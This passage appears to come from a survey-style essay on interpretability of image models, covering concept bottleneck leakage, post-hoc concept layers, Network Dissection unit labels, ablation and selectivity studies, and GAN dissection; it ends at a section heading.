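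Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can reach a reliable answer through unreliable concepts. Suppose every bathroom contained five fixtures found in no other room, and a network was right 70% of the time about whether each one was present, with independent errors. A majority vote over the five would identify bathrooms 84% of the time. But an explanation that uses hard-to-learn concepts does need evidence that the network relies on them. When a model recognises a sparrow far better than it recognises a striped chest, it may well be inferring the chest from the sparrow.

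### Building the concepts into the network

In concept bottleneck models, like those in the email and sparrow experiments, the dependence claim is true by design, at least for the concept scores taken together. The content claim may still be false, because a score named "striped chest" can carry information unrelated to chests. Researchers call this *leakage*.

We would most expect leakage when engineers train both halves of the model together, because training then rewards concept scores for helping with the answer, regardless of what they reveal about the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also happens without this incentive. They took a collection of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, that contained no 4s or 5s. They trained a network to produce two scores, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then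 they froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores.

The correct value of both concepts is "no" for every digit in the collection. The concepts therefore don't help the second network, which should be right 50% of the time but was right 69% of the time.

The scores were informative because they reflect how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", not just which side it is on. A 9 may lie nearer to that boundary than a 0 does. The "is a 4" score correlated (−0.72) with the main dimension along which these images vary, and that dimension alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

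Rounding each score to yes or no is a partial remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as ad hoc. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it with meaningless concepts. They made each concept by splitting the space of images in two at random and calling one side "true". With 10 of these concepts, a network could tell odd from even with 73% accuracy from yes-or-no labels and 83% from scores. With 100, it reached 78% and 92%. Rounding reduces leakage, but a long enough list of meaningless yes-or-no answers still identifies the image fairly well.

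Joint training makes the problem worse when a relevant concept is missing. In another of their experiments, three independent yes-or-no facts decided the answer by majority vote, and the model had concept scores for only two of them. Two facts determine the answer when they agree, but the third decides it when they don't, so the best possible accuracy from two facts alone is 75%. The bottleneck model exceeded 90% as long as training didn't put too much weight on getting the concepts right, because its two scores also contained some information about the third fact.

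One current measure of leakage, in *CBM-Bench* (2026), compares the information in a concept's score, c, with the information in its true label, c*:

leakage = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

Here y is the answer, H(y) is the uncertainty about it, and I is how much knowing the score or the label would reduce that uncertainty. In the digit experiment, the true labels don't reduce it at all, so any information the scores give about the answer is leakage. The measure compares only the amount of information, not the kind, so it can miss leakage. If a score loses half the information that "striped chest" should give about the answer but gains the same amount from the background color, its measured leakage is zero.

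### Birds without visible legs

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage may be worth having, because a model without it can't answer well when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Whether this defense works for a given model depends on what the extra information is and where it comes from.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the standard benchmark of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They first gave classifiers only the 112 concepts that a human annotator had marked for each photograph. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with reported accuracies above 70% for bottleneck models. The annotations are noisy, with one online worker per photograph, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but noise would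 need to have a very large effect to explain the gap.

Much of the problem comes from the training labels. The usual version of the dataset takes a majority vote within each species and gives every photograph of that species the same concepts, so a bird whose legs are hidden by long grass still has a labeled leg color. These labels match what the annotators marked in the individual photographs 82% of the time. A model that reported exactly what the annotators marked would therefore score 82% on concept accuracy, but the bottleneck model in the audit scored 95%. To score that high, a model has to identify the species first and then fill in the concepts that usually go with it. The standard measure of concept accuracy thus rewards a model for inferring the concepts from the species, even though the concepts are supposed to explain how it identified the species.

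Saralajew and colleagues also built a model that takes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, to show which patch was responsible. When they trained it on species-wide labels, concepts about the head peaked on or near the right part 80% of the time, and concepts about the body only 18% of the time. The model was mostly using the bird's very distinctive head as evidence about its wings, body and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figure for head concepts fell to 59% and the figure for body concepts rose to 46%. Restricting the model to small patches also reduced the species information in its concept scores. A simple classifier could identify the species of 72% of birds from an ordinary network's scores and 43% from the restricted model's, which is close to what the annotations themselves support.

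These failures also undermine another claimed advantage of bottleneck models, that a person can correct them. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, the final layer has learned to treat a high score as evidence of a species. A user who changes the score after looking at the beak then changes the model's evidence about the species, which isn't what they intended. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, but they did test *concept embedding models*, a popular variant that stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so a user watching the scores would have missed most of what changed.

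### Bottlenecks added after training

Labeling thousands of photographs with concepts takes a lot of work, so many recent systems skip it. To build a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model, researchers freeze a trained network, then train a small layer that turns its activations into concept scores and a final classifier that turns those scores into an answer. The concept labels come from a separate probe dataset or from another AI model. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, for instance, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-3 list the features of each class, and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which features each photograph showed. Their model was 72% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 76% for the original network.

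Accuracy like this provides almost no evidence about the concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept layer with random numbers and found that the models did about as well as those with the same number of real concepts. To see why, suppose a layer's activation is (3, 1), and someone gives the arbitrary directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) the names "striped" and "hooved". The scores are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. The final classifier can recover the original activation by taking half the sum and half the difference of the scores, and then do whatever the original network did. Real layers have many more units, but their activations tend to vary along relatively few dimensions, so a modest number of random directions may be enough.

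Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore examine the concept layer itself. They call it faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the pictures the model is meant for. They find that it can fail if the concept photographs differ from the pictures in the task, or if the AI model that labels the concepts makes systematic mistakes. Random mistakes do much less harm. Training on faulty labels still finds the right concept layer if the average of (label error × activation) over all pictures is zero, and random errors cancel out in this average. But if the labeling model labels a picture "boat" whenever it contains water, the errors correlate with the network's activation for water, and the concept layer learns the mistake.

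They tested this on synthetic pictures of colored, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. The table shows how often the concept layer was right, how often the complete model predicted the right class, and how often a fixed, correct rule did so from the same concept scores. Guessing would give the right class about 3% of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Class right, trained classifier | Class right, correct rule |
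|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (a vision model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is close to perfect in every row because it learns to use the scores however wrong they are. The correct rule often fails because it assumes that each score means what its label says. A label can therefore be useless even when the model's predictions are almost always right.

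In the row for Grounding DINO, the concepts are 85% accurate but almost useless to the rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector had trouble spotting the concepts in these artificial pictures. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a layer that keeps missing the ones that are present would still be right most of the time. This probably explains the 85%, and it means that concept accuracy, too, can be high for a bad concept layer.

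Their suggested remedies are only partly convincing. For mismatched photographs, they train a classifier to tell the concept pictures from the task pictures. The concepts should carry over if the classifier can't separate the two sets, but may not if it separates them easily. This measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors and needs no concept labels for the task, so it would be an easy way to check for the kind of mismatch that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. For labeling mistakes, they propose ranking the AI labelers by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. This ranks Grounding DINO best (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), but the last column of the table ranks them in the opposite order.

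These models also have a separate problem, leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the label-free design leaks strongly because its final layer picks up information about the class from the exact values of the concept scores.

### Exact contributions, uncertain names

Another drawback of a post-hoc bottleneck is that it replaces the end of the network, so it explains a different model from the one in use. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, and CLIP estimates how well each one matches each region of a picture. The method then looks for one direction per concept, so that the estimates and directions together reproduce the network's activations as closely as possible. Deleting the top concepts damages the model's predictions, though slightly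 less than with the best method that finds directions without names. This is decent evidence that the directions matter to the classifier. The names still depend on CLIP's estimates, which may be systematically wrong.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) learns its concepts instead of choosing them in advance. It aims for concept contributions that add up exactly to the class score. The network consists of *B-cos* layers, which have no constant terms, so each layer's output equals its input multiplied by a table of weights that depends on the input. Multiplying these tables together gives a single table for the whole network. A sparse autoencoder, inserted in the middle, is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this sum, so nothing can bypass the concepts. On one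 picture of a school bus, a concept for the color yellow contributed 4.3% of the class score. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than three percentage points.

The exact sum doesn't mean that removing yellow would lower the score by 4.3%. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) outputs the weighted sum of its inputs multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. For the input (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the first input contributes 1.8. Setting that input to zero reduces the weighted sum to 3.2 and the cosine to 0.8, which gives an output of 2.56. The output drops by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because removing an input also changes the cosine that scales what remains. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their contributions by deleting concepts. Removing concepts in order of contribution hurt the model faster than removing them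 in the orders given by older importance measures, so the contributions are a good guide to which concepts matter, even though they don't predict the exact effect of removing one.

Thirty-eight volunteers also rated the concepts as far more interpretable than the network's ordinary channels. But an automatic method names the concepts afterwards, by matching each one with common English words. When the model mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, the researchers traced part of the error to a concept that they took to be players' limbs. The automatic label for it, the best of three candidates, was "flexible", though the concept contributes the same amount to the score under either name.

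## Do labelled units in image classifiers do what their labels say?

In TCAV and bottleneck models, people choose the concepts and then look for them in a network or build them in. Researchers can also start with a network's existing units and search for a name for each one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this search for image classifiers. Over the next few years, other researchers argued about whether units named this way matter to the network.

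### How a unit gets its name

The classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks. Such a network slides each of its filters across the picture and computes an activation at every position. Network Dissection gives one label to the whole filter, so here a "unit" produces a coarse map for each picture instead of a single number. The best-known results come from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They dissected VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and their version of the method works like this:

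1. Run a large set of photographs through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions. Wherever the activation is above this value, the unit counts as active.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the photograph, so that it marks out an active region.
4. Mark the region that each concept occupies in each photograph. This step is called segmentation.
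5. For each concept, add up the area where the concept and the active region overlap, and divide it by the area that at least one of them covers. The result is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and discard the label if the score is below 4%.

IoU is the same measure that compared "snow" with "pale ground" in the invented example, except that it now counts area instead of photographs.

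The 2017 version had a stricter threshold, the top 0.5% of positions, and relied mostly on people to mark the concepts. Its probe dataset, Broden, merged several collections and covered 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. In the 2020 version, a second neural network marked the concepts, which allowed 1,825 of them but made the reference less reliable. On a standard test, that network's outlines of objects had an average IoU of just 23.4%.

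### What a score of 4% means

Suppose the unit is active on 1% of the total area of the photographs, and the concept covers 5%. If they overlap on x% of the area, then together they cover (1 + 5 − x)%, and a score of 4% means that

x / (6 − x) = 0.04, which gives x = 0.24 / 1.04 ≈ 0.23.

About 23% of the unit's active area lies on the concept, much more than the 5% expected by chance for an unrelated unit. But more than three quarters of the active area lies on something else, and the unit is inactive on 95% of the concept's area.

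The same score means something different for a rarer or commoner concept:

| Area the concept covers | Active area on the concept, if IoU is 4% | Active area on the concept by chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 5% | 20% |
| 15% | 62% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 4% |

The last column follows from the fixed threshold. A unit that may be active on only 1% of the area can't cover all of a concept that takes up 5%, however accurately it detects the concept. A concept that covers more than a quarter of the area can never become a unit's label, but a rare concept can, even when 92% of the unit's active area lies outside it.

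In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects that even the best units shown in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that nobody explained the 4% cutoff. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because 30% may be close to the highest score that the activation threshold allows. The second is fair. Bau and colleagues report that a different cutoff changes how many units get labels but not how networks rank against each other. That is enough to defend the cutoff for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it gives no reason to believe the label on any particular unit.

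Freiesleben also points out that in ResNet, the network with the most labeled concepts, only a small fraction of units reached 4% with any concept, and 37 units shared the label "airplane". The duplicate labels aren't necessarily wrong, because units with the same label often respond to things that look different. Each of the 37 may respond most to a different kind or part of an airplane, in which case "airplane" is too broad a label for any of them.

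Another worry is that a search through more than a thousand concepts will find a passable name for anything. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly mixing the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, into 256 new directions. This mixing is a rotation, which the later layers can undo exactly, so the network can give the same answers as before. If the search alone produced the labels, the new directions should have matched as many concepts as the old units, but they matched 80% fewer. This is good evidence that the units had some special relation to the concepts, although it doesn't show that each unit got the right label.

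The list of concepts limits what the method can find. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets, but each gets a single label. People described one AlexNet unit as detecting horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". The labels also depend on the photographs used. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that about half of a network's labelled neurons received different labels when the probe dataset changed.

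### Asking people whether the labels fit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate the labels for AlexNet, using a procedure described in a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). First, three people wrote short descriptions of the image patches that activated each unit most. Other raters checked these descriptions, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its descriptions. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 pictures with the active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. They didn't know whether the phrase came from a person or from the method.

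| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worse than people's descriptions in every layer, but they improved in the later layers, where units respond to objects instead of colors and textures. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the labels on object units and only 39% of those on texture units. People had described the texture units well (96%), so the problem was the method or its vocabulary.

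These percentages leave out every unit that people couldn't describe. Of all 256 units in the fifth layer, raters accepted labels for roughly 138 (54%), and of all 96 in the first layer, about 21 (22%). Some of the excluded units may have had good labels that nobody rated.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most, the same kind of check that gave "animal" a perfect score as a label for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into a pair of sanity checks in 2025. They describe a unit and its label as two lists, one recording how active the unit is on each input and the other recording whether the concept is present. Methods from 19 earlier studies turn out to be different ways of comparing these two lists. The checks then damage the list for a good label and see whether the score gets worse:

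- The *missing labels test* removes half of the concept's examples at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The *extra labels test* doubles the number of examples by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests. The researchers tried 18 measures on vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Only five passed, including IoU, whose score fell for 94% of real units when labels were missing and for almost 100% when there were extra ones. The measure behind the human ratings, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label, failed the extra labels test. Its score didn't fall for any unit, because adding the label to other pictures can't reduce the share of top pictures that fit it.

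The 71% in the table is therefore generous, and IoU is the better way to score a label, though not the best available. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct labels were already known, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ordinary correlation coefficient averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the raters' measure 0.67. IoU probably scores lower than correlation because it records only whether a unit is active, not how strongly. The researchers note that the sanity checks are a minimum requirement for a reliable measure, so one that passes may still mislead in other ways.

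### The airplane unit

The most convincing single label in the 2020 study belongs to unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The network had learned from pictures labeled with scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", never "airplane". Network Dissection still labeled the unit "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues tested the unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet, whose photographs the network hadn't seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes the unit detects and the share of other pictures it correctly rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

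The label is clearly informative, and it held up on new data. But both numbers are compatible with a unit that mostly responds to other things. Five of the network's scene categories are connected with aviation, and they make up about 1.4% of the photographs in the dissection. Even if airplanes filled every one of those photographs and appeared nowhere else, an IoU of 9% would mean that only about 20% of the unit's active area was on airplanes. With airplanes of a realistic size, the share would be lower still. The share is low partly because the threshold counts a unit as active on 1% of the area even when the concept is much rarer than that.

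The ImageNet result has a similar weakness. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit correctly classifies 85.6% of airplane pictures and 85.6% of all other pictures, then in a set with one picture from each class it would, on average, detect 1.7 of the 2 airplanes and wrongly activate on about 144 of the other 998 pictures. When the unit is active, the probability that the picture shows an airplane would rise from 0.2% to only about 1.2%.

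Balanced accuracy of this kind also fails the missing labels test. Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 photographs, a unit is active only on 20 airplanes and 20 helicopters. It is active on every airplane and inactive on 9,960 of the other 9,980 photographs, so its balanced accuracy as an airplane detector is 99.9%. Its IoU for "airplane", counted in photographs, is only 50%, which is a much better warning that the label is too narrow.

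*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured false alarms directly, in a different scene classifier. A neuron labeled "building" was active on 89% of pictures of buildings found through Google Images, but also on 72% of pictures without buildings. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced false alarms to 12%. Combining neurons also reduced false alarms. One of several neurons labeled "skyscraper" was active on 99% of pictures of skyscrapers and 70% of other pictures, while a group of four was active together on 81% of pictures of skyscrapers and 13% of other pictures.

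The paper proposes publishing each label's false alarm rate beside it as an error margin. This is sensible, but the rate can differ on new pictures. For a neuron labeled "buffet", the false alarm rate at a low threshold was 12% on the Google pictures and 26% on a standard set of scene photographs.

### Ski resorts without the snow unit

All of this evidence concerns the response claim. Bau and colleagues tested whether VGG-16 relies on its labeled units by removing them without retraining the network. They first ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. The top four were labeled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs.

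| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Naming any of 365 scenes (guessing: 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's recognition of ski resorts thus depended almost entirely on 20 units, which it hardly needed for other scenes. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment for all 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

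This is strong evidence for the dependence claim, at least for groups of units, but not for the content claim. As in the invented example, the "snow" unit could matter because it carries information about snow, pale ground or some texture that ski slopes share, and ablation removes all of these at once.

The labels and the ranking aren't independent. A unit that helps to recognise ski resorts will usually be active on pictures of them, so Network Dissection will tend to name it after something visible in those pictures. This makes it less surprising that the labels (snow, mountains, houses and trees) are things a person would look for in a ski resort. The match is still some further evidence, because the labels also have to fit the other photographs.

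Another experiment in the same study casts more doubt on the labels. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort in a way people couldn't see, and the network then classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and units labeled "bed" and "sofa" became active in places where there was no bed or sofa. The researchers conclude that the alteration works by fooling the network's object detectors. That may be right, since a detector can make mistakes, but we would expect the same result if the "bed" unit responded to a faint pattern that happens to accompany beds in ordinary photographs. In either case, the network's answer followed the units' activations, which no longer correctly indicated whether the picture contained beds or snow.

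### Do selective units matter?

The ski resort experiment came after a dispute about whether researchers should study such units at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one of the classes that its network has to recognise. Their *class selectivity* index is

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

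where a is the unit's average activation on its favorite class and b is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

They then ablated the units one at a time and compared the damage with the selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.095, where 1 would mean that more selective units always matter more. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which study highly selective units may be misleading. (They set units to zero because replacing activations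 with their averages did more damage in their tests, so the average isn't always the safer choice.)

The conclusion of Morcos and colleagues doesn't transfer easily to concept labels, because a unit can represent a clear concept without preferring one class. For example, a CIFAR-10 unit for fur might have an activation of 10 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 1 on the other six classes. Its class selectivity would be only 0.43, whereas a unit with an activation of 10 on frogs and 1 on everything else would score 0.82. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't measure selectivity for features like fur.

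Some studies have measured the damage from removing a unit over all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that this hides what the unit does. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from AlexNet, overall accuracy on 365 scenes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one scene in 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to detect in the average. In the most extreme case, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by 10 points or more.

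Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it hurts overall performance, but found that selectivity predicts fairly well the damage to the worst-affected class. Almost any change will look harmful when judged by the worst-affected of 365 classes, so they repeated the experiment with random directions in place of units. Removing a unit usually did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did.

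The two groups' results are compatible, but the second group's are more relevant here because there is no reason to expect a bed unit to help with recognising waterfalls. Freiesleben finds the reply less convincing and puts the typical loss for a class at about 8%. He guesses that ResNet would still recognise airplanes nearly as well if all 37 of its airplane units were removed. No one had run that test, and the ski resort results suggest he may be wrong, since removing 20 units together did far more damage than removing 4. But those were the 20 most damaging units for ski resorts, not the 20 with the most fitting labels, so his guess is still worth testing.

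### Training networks without selective units

Ablation misses information that other units also carry. It also removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit, a limitation that applies to both sides. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. Training normally minimises a measure of the network's errors. They subtracted α times the units' average selectivity from this measure, so that a negative α penalised selective units and a positive α rewarded them.

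In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost no accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of about 2.5, and only 2 percentage points when it was reduced by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. Networks penalised for selectivity were also less selective in directions that combine many units, which suggests that they had not simply moved their selectivity there from single units.

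These experiments show that a classifier doesn't need units that prefer single classes, though *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that such units do matter during the first stages of learning. A given network can still depend on particular units, even if a differently trained one would not. VGG-16, for example, lost its ability to recognise ski resorts when 20 units were removed. The experiments do undermine the assumption that good classifiers must contain units that can be neatly labelled, so failing to find them doesn't necessarily mean the search was at fault.

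### A prediction that could fail

In a companion paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame much of the confusion on claims too vague to test. They take the example of neurons that respond to particular features and improve the claim step by step:

- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No result could refute this, because nobody has said what a foundation is.
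- If feature selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This can be tested, but such neurons could exist without mattering.
- If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy. This makes a causal prediction, but not about any particular feature.
- Ablating neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, then removing a direction for curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

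The last version is much better because it connects the label to specific inputs and states what a rival theory predicts. Similarly, Freiesleben would accept that a unit represents a concept if the unit activates when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating the unit changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments partly provides such a test. They trained a simple program to predict which scene's classification would suffer most if a unit were removed, given only the unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts. They trained it on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. It chose the right scene out of 365 for 38.7% of units, slightly more often than programs that used the units' responses to the scenes themselves. So a unit's overlap with concepts helps predict its role, even in networks the program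 wasn't trained on.

This still can't separate snow from pale ground, because under either label we would expect removing the unit to make the network worse at recognising ski resorts. A better experiment would use pictures that fit only one of the labels, such as grey slush on a city street and a white beach in full sun. If the unit matters because it carries information about snow, removing it should make the network worse at recognising the slushy street but not the beach.

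## Do labelled units in image generators draw what their labels say?

Image generators allow a more direct test of unit labels than classifiers do, because their output is a picture. If units labelled "tree" draw trees, ablating them should visibly remove trees from the picture. Ablating a classifier's "snow" unit can only change which scene the classifier names, so researchers have to infer from its mistakes what information the unit carried.

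The early experiments used *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) explains that a GAN consists of two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates how likely a picture is to be a real photograph rather than the generator's output. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. In theory, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than give every picture a 50% chance of being real. The trained generator can then make new pictures from new random numbers.

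Units in an image generator help to determine the picture, whereas a classifier's units respond to one. Bau and colleagues point out in their 2020 study that a generator's unit for lamp shades can't be detecting lamp shades, since it is active before there is a picture. A layer of the generator must also encode any trees in the picture, because the later layers compute the whole picture from it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, asked instead whether a small set of units controls the trees while the other units hardly affect them.

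### Labelling the units

The researchers studied generators trained on photographs of one kind of place, such as churches or living rooms, with no information about which objects the photographs contained. They labelled units much as in Network Dissection, but compared each unit's active region with the objects in the picture the generator produced. One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. This isn't comparable with the airplane unit's 9%, because in 2018 the researchers chose the most informative activation threshold for each pairing of unit and concept instead of using a fixed one.

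Raters mostly accepted the automatic labels. For each of the 512 units in one layer of a living room generator, five to nine workers described the pictures that activated it most. At least half the workers used the same word for 201 units. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of these units, and raters accepted 149 of them.

The rejected labels weren't necessarily wrong. In one case, people saw mostly sofas in the 20 pictures where a unit was most active, while the method counted mostly ceilings across 1,000 pictures. As with the classifiers, the list of concepts also limited the labels. One unit was active on white stripes at the top and bottom of pictures, which the segmentation model had no label for.

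### Removing trees

In their main 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in one layer of a church generator by their IoU with trees and set the top 20 to zero. This reduced the number of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building that it doesn't show. But the later layers may have computed those parts only after the trees were removed.

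This supports the label better than the ski resort experiment did, because the researchers could see that trees disappeared and buildings didn't. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help draw trees.

Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms by ablating 20 units for each type of object, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that some objects are optional in the generator's scenes and others are essential. A simpler explanation is that more units draw the common objects. In a living room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so ablating 20 of them would leave 45. Ablating every matching unit would help decide between the two explanations.

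### Matching trees and making trees

IoU measures where a unit is active, not how much it contributes to the picture. The 2018 study therefore also chose units by their *average causal effect*. For trees, this is

effect = (tree area with the units forced on − tree area with the units at zero) / usual tree area

If trees cover 30% of the tested area when the units are forced on, 8% when they are set to zero and 20% normally, the effect is (30 − 8)/20 = 1.1.

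There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to alter it, then adjusted all the numbers together to increase the effect on trees while keeping the numbers small. The units with the highest final numbers affected trees more than the units with the highest IoU did.

The two rankings can differ. Suppose unit A is active on exactly the area that trees occupy, but the later layers give it little weight, so ablating it removes only 1% of the tree pixels. Unit B is active on all the trees and on an equal area of hedges, and ablating it removes half the tree pixels. Unit A has an IoU of 1 with trees and unit B has only 0.5, although unit B does far more to draw them. "Foliage" would also be a better label for unit B than "tree". Choosing units by IoU can therefore miss the ones that matter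 most, and choosing them by effect can find units that also do other things.

Turning off the 20 units chosen by IoU still removed more than half of the tree pixels, so the gap shouldn't be overstated. But the search for causal units started from the IoU scores, which may have made the two sets of units more similar than they would otherwise have been.

### Doors need buildings

Forcing units on is a harder test than removing them, because the object has to appear where there was none. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units that best matched doors in the church generator and forced them to a high activation at every location in 10,000 pictures, one location at a time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially over existing windows, but almost never on trees or in the sky. Each new door had a size and style that suited its building.

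In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues traced the added activation through later layers and found that the same change grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. They write that a door can be "vetoed later", but leave open how the later layers do this. The label "door" therefore describes the effect fairly well but leaves out the conditions under which it occurs. A label such as "adds a door if there is a wall to put it in" would predict the result better, although part of that rule depends on other units.

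A label can also wrongly suggest that only one unit draws an object. Unit 314 in a generator of kitchen images matched windows. Bau and colleagues collected 800 pictures in which windows covered more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they didn't. The unit's peak activation predicted which group a picture belonged to with 78.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, presumably by using other units.

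### One segmentation model for both jobs

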